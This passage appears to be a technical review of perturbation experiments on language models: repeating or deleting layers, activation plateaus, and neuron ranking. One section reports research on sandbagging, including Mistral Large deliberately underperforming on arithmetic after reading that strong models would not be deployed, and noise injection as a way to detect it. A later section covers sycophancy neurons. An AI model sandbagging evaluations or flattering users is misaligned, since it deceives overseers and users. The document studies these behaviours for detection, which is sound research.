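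Lad and colleagues drew on these and further experiments to propose four stages of processing. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, the next ones build up features of the text, later ones turn these into predictions, and the last ones sharpen the predictions. Deleting and swapping layers gave evidence for a boundary between sensitive early layers and more interchangeable middle ones. It gave less evidence about what the layers in each stage do, so the proposal also needed other kinds of experiment.

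Some of this was already visible without perturbation. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) point to the "logit lens", a technique from 2020 that converts the residual stream into logits before the last layer. Later layers typically refine these intermediate predictions instead of replacing them. No one had shown that attribution misses the stages. An attribution score measures how much a layer contributes in its usual place, so it does not test whether the layer could work somewhere else.

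### Running seven layers twice

If a model tolerates the loss of middle layers, it may also tolerate running them more than once. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) reports that repeating middle layers improved a model. David Noel Ng, a hobbyist working on two gaming graphics cards, took Qwen2-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and ran a block of seven middle layers twice, without any further training. If $g$ stands for the block and $x$ for the stream that enters it, the later layers received $g(g(x))$ instead of $g(x)$. In mid-2024 the resulting model, RYS-XLarge, reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ranked open models on six benchmarks.

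The leaderboard result is stronger evidence than most self-reported results because Hugging Face ran the tests and Ng had chosen the block using different questions. His were hard arithmetic problems and EQ-Bench, in which a model rates the emotions of people in a dialogue. A block that suited only his questions by luck would probably not have done well on the leaderboard.

His wider claims are less well supported. Writing as dnhkng on the forum Hacker News, in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, he said performance had improved on all the benchmarks, but some scores in his table of results did not rise. He also said that repeating a single layer does nothing and that only blocks of about seven layers work. He inferred from this that training creates "circuits" in the stack of layers that function only as a whole.

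Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, weakens that inference. He tested thousands of arrangements of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotion scenarios, then tested 397 of the best on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 scenarios. Repeating layers 26 to 33 gave the highest total gain, 0.129 summed over two scores that each run from 0 to 1. Repeating layer 33 alone gave 0.112, or 87% of that. A circuit that works only as a whole should not give most of its benefit when only one layer is repeated, though Ng takes the results as support for a small, well-defined circuit around layers 30 to 34.

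The second round of tests also shows how much a small set of questions can inflate a measured gain. The best arrangement had gained 0.240 in the first round, nearly twice the largest gain in the second. The highest of thousands of scores is likely to shrink somewhat on retesting, although the new arithmetic questions also had a different mix of difficulty. The gain from repeating layer 33 grew instead. When Ng first repeated each layer separately, none raised the emotion score by more than 0.013, but on the larger set layer 33 raised it by 0.095. Unless the set-ups differed in some other way, 16 scenarios were too few to judge a single layer.

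### Replications by other people

A blogger repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers (Austin's Nerdy Things, *One Layer, +12%*). The most efficient change was repeating layer 21 alone, which raised the combined arithmetic and emotion score by 11.9%, from 1.054 to 1.179, with 2.8% more computation. Repeating layers 14 to 35 raised the score by 14.0% but required 61% more computation. Repeating blocks that began in the first few layers often produced garbage.

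The measured gain from repeating layer 21 is probably too high, because the blogger used the same 32 questions to choose among 666 arrangements and to score the winner. Of the 35 single-layer repeats, 14 beat the original model. About half would have done so if repeating a layer only moved scores up or down at random, so this count is no evidence that single repeats generally help.

In Ng's 27-billion-parameter model, repeating layer 33 alone achieved most of the gain that any arrangement did, and Ng's table shows that it made the model about 1.5% larger. Austin's Nerdy Things reports the 1.5% as the gain, contrasts it with the 11.9%, and concludes that single layers help small models much more than large ones. The two experiments agree more closely on this point than the blogger thought, and in both the best single layer was a little past the middle of the stack.

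*RYS on small language models*, another set of self-reported tests, covers Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For the largest, only one of 63 arrangements improved arithmetic, emotion and reasoning scores together. About eight would have done so if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. Most repeats evidently did some harm, and the single success could easily be luck.

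Panuganti, an independent researcher, used a larger test of 250 questions on mathematics and reasoning. The last column converts his percentages into numbers of questions.

| Model | Parameters | Original | With repeated layers | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
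| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral | 7.2 billion | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 billion | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

He concludes that repetition helps models of up to 3 billion parameters and harms larger ones, but several of the changes are too small to support this on their own. The Mistral result is more informative because it shows that a large gain on a few questions can accompany a loss on a broader test. Repeating three early layers had raised the same model's accuracy on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, which fits a rise from five to 12 correct answers out of 17.

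Researchers also disagree about where the useful layers are. Panuganti found them mainly in the first quarter of the stack and near its end. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) repeated only the attention part of a layer, without the MLP, and often found significant gains from the initial layers, which Ng says should not be repeated. Because of that difference in method, their results do not directly conflict with Ng's, but they make it harder to believe that every model has the same kind of reasoning block in the middle.

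### Controlled tests of repetition

Academic groups that tried many blocks found that plain repetition usually makes a model worse. Lys and colleagues ran every possible block of Gemma 2 2B three times and tested the model on WinoGrande, a benchmark of ambiguous pronouns. Every arrangement did worse than the original. When they averaged the repeated states with the original one, accuracy rose from 68.75% to 69.53% for the best block, but the standard error was about 1.3 points, and they had chosen the block on the same benchmark. Most of the gains on other benchmarks were equally small. Random changes of the same size did not produce gains, which is some evidence that the second pass computes something useful.

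Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, offer an explanation for why plain repetition fails. A block adds an update to the stream, and the later layers have learned to work with the result of one such update. Suppose a block moves a number halfway to 4. Starting from 0, one pass gives 2, which the later layers expect, while two passes give 3. If each of the two passes makes only half of its usual update, the number goes to 1 and then to 1.75, which is close to 2 again. Chen and colleagues therefore use several reduced updates,

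$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(g(x_k) - x_k\bigr),$$

where $K$ is the number of passes, and mix the result with the output of the ordinary single pass.

With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, and scores improved or stayed about the same in most of the 45 combinations of model and benchmark. The block has to be small. In Qwen3-1.7B, repeating four middle layers with reduced updates raised average accuracy over 16 tasks by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 layers lowered it by 27.73.

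Beating the original model's score is weak evidence that repeating layers is worthwhile, because repetition takes additional computation for every word. Repeating $m$ of $N$ layers multiplies the computation by $(N+m)/N$. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) asked whether that additional computation could be better used in another way. They repeated nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, which takes 25% more computation per word. Accuracy went from 89.4% to 91.4% on school mathematics problems and from 76.0% to 76.6% on harder ones, and neither difference was statistically significant. Qwen3-14B took about 1.3 times as long as the model with repeated layers and did significantly better on the harder problems.

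Sukthanker and Cameron also trained models with a repeated block and compared each with a model trained the same way without repetition. At 0.8 billion parameters, repetition raised average accuracy from 44.2% to 48.3%, and an advantage remained when the model without repetition could use the same amount of computation by giving longer answers. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, repetition brought no significant gain. This matches Panuganti's pattern but doesn't explain Ng's result with a 72-billion-parameter model.

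Sukthanker and Cameron found another source of false gains while searching for a good block to repeat. Many repeats improved the model's text prediction only by making its overconfident predictions less extreme. Dividing all the logits by a suitable number does the same without repeating anything, so they applied that correction before comparing blocks.

Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, let the model skip some layers and repeat others, in an arrangement that could differ for each question. They report that the model could then do better with fewer layers. However, according to *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs* (2026), the search for these arrangements used the correct answer to each question. A search through enough arrangements will often find the right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question by luck. The result shows that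 a suitable arrangement often exists, but using it in practice requires choosing it without knowing the answer.

### What repetition says about stages

Ng believes that early layers translate text into an internal language, middle layers reason in it and late layers translate back. He thinks a middle block can run twice because its input and output are both in that internal language. The sharp drops in performance from repeating early or late blocks fit this idea. They also fit a simpler explanation, which the deletion studies suggest, that middle layers make smaller or more interchangeable updates.

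He also looked for the stages directly by comparing the activations of Qwen3.5-27B on four sentences, a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Averaged over the layers, the cosine similarity was 0.920 for the same content in different languages and 0.882 for different content in the same language. This supports a shared representation of meaning, but four sentences are a very small sample. *LLM Neuroanatomy II* also subtracts the average of the four activations at each layer, after which the sentences that share only a language have negative similarities. Ng interprets this as the model actively separating content from language. But four vectors with their average removed add up to zero, so some pairs must have negative similarities in any model.

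Gradients could have helped in the search for blocks. Let $y = g(x)$ be the block's ordinary output and $F(y) = g(y) - y$ what a second pass would add. If the later layers receive $y + \alpha F(y)$, then $\alpha = 0$ is the original model and $\alpha = 1$ is plain repetition. For a metric $m$, the estimated effect of the repetition is

$$\nabla_y m \cdot F(y).$$

One backward pass gives the gradients at every layer, so scoring a block takes only one more run through that block. Ng and the bloggers instead tried blocks one by one, Sukthanker and Cameron compared blocks by how well the model predicted text, and Panuganti used statistics of the activations. None of these studies used gradients to look for the effect, so they don't show that gradients fail to detect it.

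Gradients might well have missed the effect of repeating layers if someone had used them to look for it. Chen and colleagues found that small updates can help where full ones do harm, so the metric may rise at first as $\alpha$ increases from 0, then fall below its starting value before $\alpha$ reaches 1. The slope at $\alpha = 0$ would then wrongly predict that plain repetition ($\alpha = 1$) helps. A learned decomposition could instead show which features become stronger or weaker on the second pass. But an SAE trained on ordinary runs may reconstruct the second-pass activations poorly, because no layer normally receives its own output.

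## What adding noise or a direction has shown

Deleting or repeating a layer is a change of one fixed size. Researchers can also add noise or a direction to a network's activations or weights and gradually increase the amount to see how the output depends on it. In several such experiments, the output hardly changed at first and then changed abruptly.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), tested how GPT-2 small responds when one of its activations is slightly wrong. They ran the model on ten-token passages and took the residual stream vector near the start of the network, at the last token. They rotated this vector in a random direction while keeping its length constant, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation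 reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region an activation plateau.

The plateau seems specific to activations the model itself produces. Perturbations that started from artificial activations with the same average and pattern of variation as real ones began to change the predictions immediately.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. One pair came from "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in". With $A$ and $B$ for the activations at the last word after the first layer, they replaced $A$ with

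$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

and increased $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The output stayed close to its original value, jumped somewhere along the way, and then stayed close to the output for $B$. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, while models with random weights showed almost none. Janiak and colleagues found similar behaviour in several model families but not in Gemma, although later researchers did measure plateaus in Gemma-2-9B with rotations.

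Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large form gradually, with each layer flattening the response a little more and sharpening the jump. When they held the outputs of the MLP layers constant during the interpolation, the plateaus disappeared, while holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Saturated attention was therefore not the main cause here, although it could in principle produce the same shape.

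### What a slope misses

Suppose the output stays at 0 until the rotation reaches an edge, then rises to 1 over the next 3 degrees and stays there. The edge is at 40 degrees in one network and 80 degrees in another. The slope and curvature at the starting point are zero in both networks, so a gradient estimate, even with a second-order correction, predicts that a 60-degree rotation has no effect in either. But that rotation would raise the first network's output to 1.

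Real plateaus usually have a small slope, but two networks with the same slope can still have plateaus that end in different places. If the metric is KL divergence, the slope at the starting point is exactly zero, which is also a problem for edge attribution patching.

Averaging slopes along the rotation, as integrated gradients does along a straight line, works only if some of the points fall on the steep part. With ten points, every 6 degrees from 3 to 57, none falls between 40 and 43, so the estimate for the first network is still zero. With 60 points, one in the middle of each degree, the estimate is correct. A researcher who only wants the effect of a 60-degree rotation can measure it with one additional forward pass. To find the angle where the output crosses her threshold, she can repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range. If it crosses only once, seven passes narrow 180 degrees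 to less than 1.5.

Derivatives are still useful for studying plateaus if the researcher computes them in the right places. Shinkle and Heimersheim calculated how sensitive each MLP's output was to its input at every step of the interpolation. Sensitivity was low on the plateaus and rose sharply at the boundary between them. But they had to move the activation to the boundary before a derivative could reveal that rise.

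### Error correction and features

Heimersheim and Mendel expected plateaus because of superposition. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another, so the network needs some way to ignore the interference. If it ignores any feature with a strength below 0.2, a change of length 0.3 spread evenly over nine perpendicular features has no effect, because it adds 0.1 to each. A change of the same length along one feature adds 0.3, which is above the threshold.

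By this reasoning, a plateau should end sooner in the direction of a feature than in a random direction. As a rough test, Heimersheim and Mendel rotated activations towards other real activations, which should differ from the originals in relatively few features, and the plateaus did end sooner than in random directions. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result because further work suggested that most of the difference might disappear with a better choice of random directions. He and Mendel had also warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unfamiliar activations.

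A more careful test compares candidate features with mixtures of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", by averaging the differences between their activations. They rotated activations of Gemma-2-9B in one such direction, in another, and in mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the plateau ended. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sines of the angles for the two pure directions, $s$ is the sine for a mixture and $\varphi$ sets the proportions, they fit

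$$\left(\frac{s\cos\varphi}{s_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s\sin\varphi}{s_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

At $p = 2$, splitting a change between the two directions makes no difference after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. Above 2, a mixture has to go further than either pure direction before the plateau ends, as one would expect if the network has a separate threshold for each feature. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the equation gives $s = s_1 \times 2^{1/2 - 1/p}$. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the median $p$ into the extra change a mixture needs.

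| Directions | Median $p$ | Additional change for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| From matched sentences | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Most active SAE features | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Trained to have a large effect | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| From randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The candidate features differ consistently but only slightly from the controls, and the result for matched sentences held in six models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the difference would be larger if they knew the model's true features. In a small artificial network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. This makes their explanation plausible, but the numbers would be the same if these directions were only weakly privileged in the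 language model.

They also acknowledge that plateaus may arise without error correction, either because training makes a network robust or because the network pushes slightly unusual activations back towards typical ones. In preliminary experiments, a search for the directions with the highest $p$ found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high $p$ is not enough to identify a feature. SAE features do not fully account for the plateaus either. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found weaker plateaus around activations they had assembled from such features.

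### Random noise in the weights

Adding random noise to a trained model's weights should normally make it perform worse. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) tested whether noise could instead improve the scores of models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. The score should rise if the noise disrupts whatever makes the model give wrong answers before it damages its underlying abilities.

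The experiments made models underperform in three ways. Some models were told to answer badly. Others were "password-locked", meaning developers had trained them to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was told to do its best but was also given a note saying that developers would not deploy a model that was too good at arithmetic.

In a typical trial, Tice and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the weights at about 100 levels, with standard deviations of up to 0.01, and ran the test at each level. They divided the best score by the score without noise, so a ratio of 1 means that no level of noise improved the score. The table shows some of their results. Each comes from five trials, except the one for Mistral Large, for which they report a single measurement.

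| Model and test | Cause of underperformance | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | Instructions | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, school mathematics | Password lock | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | Note about deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

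Single trials often worked too. For Llama-3-8B, 61% of trials gave a higher ratio than any trial of the same model under normal instructions, and for the password-locked Mistral-7B all of them did. Each trial takes the best result from many noise levels, so these percentages do not show that a single random change usually helps.

The controls rule out several other explanations. To check whether the longer instructions had caused the effect, Tice and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts that differed only in the percentage of correct answers allowed. Noise still raised the score by more than 10% whenever the limit was below 70%. Noise had almost no benefit for the password-locked models when the prompt included the password. For Mistral Large, they reversed the note so that a poor score would prevent deployment.

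A multiple-choice score can also rise without revealing any hidden knowledge. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.29 means Phi-3-medium started below 10%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so noise that just made its answers random would multiply its score by more than 2.5. The mathematics results are better evidence because the models had to work out a number, which they could rarely guess. With noise, Mistral Large's score on 30 problems rose from 66.6% to 100% in two cases, and its written reasoning in those cases did not mention the note.

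Tice and colleagues suggest that the increases are distinctive enough to detect sandbagging without a normal version of the model for comparison, but their results make this doubtful for the weaker cases. Llama-3-8B had a ratio of 1.18 when it underperformed on hazardous knowledge, but it reached 1.14 on mathematics under normal instructions.

There was also no single best noise level. On the same general-knowledge test, the best level was 0.0004 for Mistral-7B and 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B. Scores kept improving as the researchers tried more random draws, up to 100, but at different rates for different models. A tester therefore has to search over both the noise level and the random draws, and five full trials take about 500 runs of the test.

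All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and only Mistral Large underperformed without instructions or training to do so. Even then, removing one phrase about monitoring from its prompt restored normal performance without any noise. Tice and colleagues also caution that the method might work less well on harder tasks, where noise could destroy the ability before it disrupts the underperformance.

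An ordinary gradient would not predict the average effect of this noise. If $\epsilon$ is the random change to the weights and $g$ is the gradient of a smooth metric, such as the log-probability of the right answers, the first-order estimate is $g \cdot \epsilon$. It averages to zero over many draws because positive and negative changes are equally likely. The leading term in the average effect is

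$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \sum_i h_i,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $h_i$ is the curvature for weight $i$. Even this describes only small amounts of noise. Tice and colleagues did not test gradient attribution on the same problem, so their result shows that random perturbation can reveal hidden abilities, not that gradients had missed them. Nor does the noise show where in the network the underperformance comes from.

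### Ranking neurons from two forward passes

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, did compare their method with gradients. It ranks MLP neurons by running the model on two versions of a prompt, with no backward pass. The metric is the difference between the average logits of two sets of possible first words in the answer. To study whether a model accepts a user's false claim, for example, they used "No" and "Yes". Each neuron's score is

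$$I_n = c_n\,\Delta a_n,$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two prompts and $c_n$ is how much each unit of activation adds directly to the metric. If a neuron raises "No" over "Yes" by 0.5 per unit and its activation rises by 3 when the claim is false, its score is 1.5. The researchers can read $c_n$ from the model's weights.

The method is close to attribution patching. Both multiply $\Delta a_n$ by a slope, but $c_n$ covers only the neuron's direct path to the output, while attribution patching's slope also includes the neuron's influence on later layers. In models such as Gemma, additional normalization makes the direct slope inaccurate, so Liu and colleagues replace $c_n$ with a slope measured by moving the neuron's activation slightly up and down. The score is then essentially the attribution-patching estimate, obtained without backpropagation.

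They compared their ranking with those from plain gradients, gradient × activation and integrated gradients by setting the top 10 or 50 neurons in each ranking to zero. The table shows how far the metric then fell for their ranking and for the best of the three gradient methods in each case. A negative number means the metric rose.

| Model | Probing, 10 neurons | Best gradient, 10 neurons | Probing, 50 neurons | Best gradient, 50 neurons |
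|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −4.5% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2% | 40.7% | 61.2% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.4% | 31.5% | 56.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.7% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −3.6% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 25.2% | 30.2% | 43.4% |

Perturbation probing was clearly better on Qwen3-4B and clearly worse on both Llama models. With 50 neurons, the best gradient method was ahead on five of the six models, though only narrowly on the smallest. Choosing the best of three gradient methods after seeing the results favours gradients somewhat, and the results don't support a general advantage for either approach.

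Liu and colleagues explain their successes by saying that gradients find neurons that are important whatever the task, while their own method finds those that matter for one behaviour. This isn't quite right, because the gradient of a metric also depends on the behaviour that the metric measures. A more likely advantage is their second prompt, which shows which neurons respond to the relevant difference. Attribution patching uses that information too, but they did not include it in the comparison, so the result on Qwen3-4B cannot show whether avoiding the backward pass helped. Avoiding it does save memory, since they estimate that gradient methods need about three times as much.

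### What the high-ranking neurons do

The researchers also used their ranking to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They asked Qwen3.5-2B 30 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer by suggesting a wrong one. The model gave in on 36.7% of the questions, and on none after the researchers set 20 high-ranking neurons to zero.

But the same change made the model worse at correcting mistakes. On 200 prompts that contained a false claim, removing 10 neurons lowered the share the model corrected from 51.5% to zero. Doubling the activity of 10 neurons raised the share from 52% to 88%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons make the model question the previous statement. This helps when the user's statement is false but does harm when the model's own answer was right.

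Some of these effects would have been hard to predict from scoring each neuron separately. In a test with 16 prompts, removing one neuron changed the answer to one prompt and removing another changed two, but removing both changed five. The results also depend on the metric, which covers only the first word of the answer. When a researcher asked whether the capital of France was London, the model without the 10 neurons began with "Yes" and then explained that the capital was Paris.

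A neuron with a high score did not always control the behaviour. Liu and colleagues found neurons in Qwen3-4B that responded strongly to whether the prompt was in English or Chinese, but removing as many as 200 of them never made the model answer an English prompt in Chinese.

Adding a direction to the residual stream at one layer can switch the language a model writes in. In one experiment, the direction was the average output vector for five common Chinese characters minus the average for five common English words. Adding a multiple of it at layer 20 while the model was writing switched the answer to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts. As with activation plateaus, the effect depended on the amount added. In tests at layer 18, a multiplier below about 30 had no effect on the language, while one above 40 nearly always changed it.

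The layer at which the direction was added mattered just as much. On a question about the capital of France, adding it at the first layer produced repetitive nonsense, and adding it at layer 12 produced a partly Chinese answer about Belgium. When it was added at layer 18 or 19, the model gave the correct answer in Chinese. When it was added at layer 22 or later, the model answered in English as usual.

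Only three of the 19 models that Liu and colleagues tested switched languages reliably, and all three were bilingual. Similar directions for mathematics, code and factual recall had no effect. Where the method worked, the direction could override the language the model would otherwise use. As with successful edits to stored facts, this does not prove that the same direction normally determines the model's output language.
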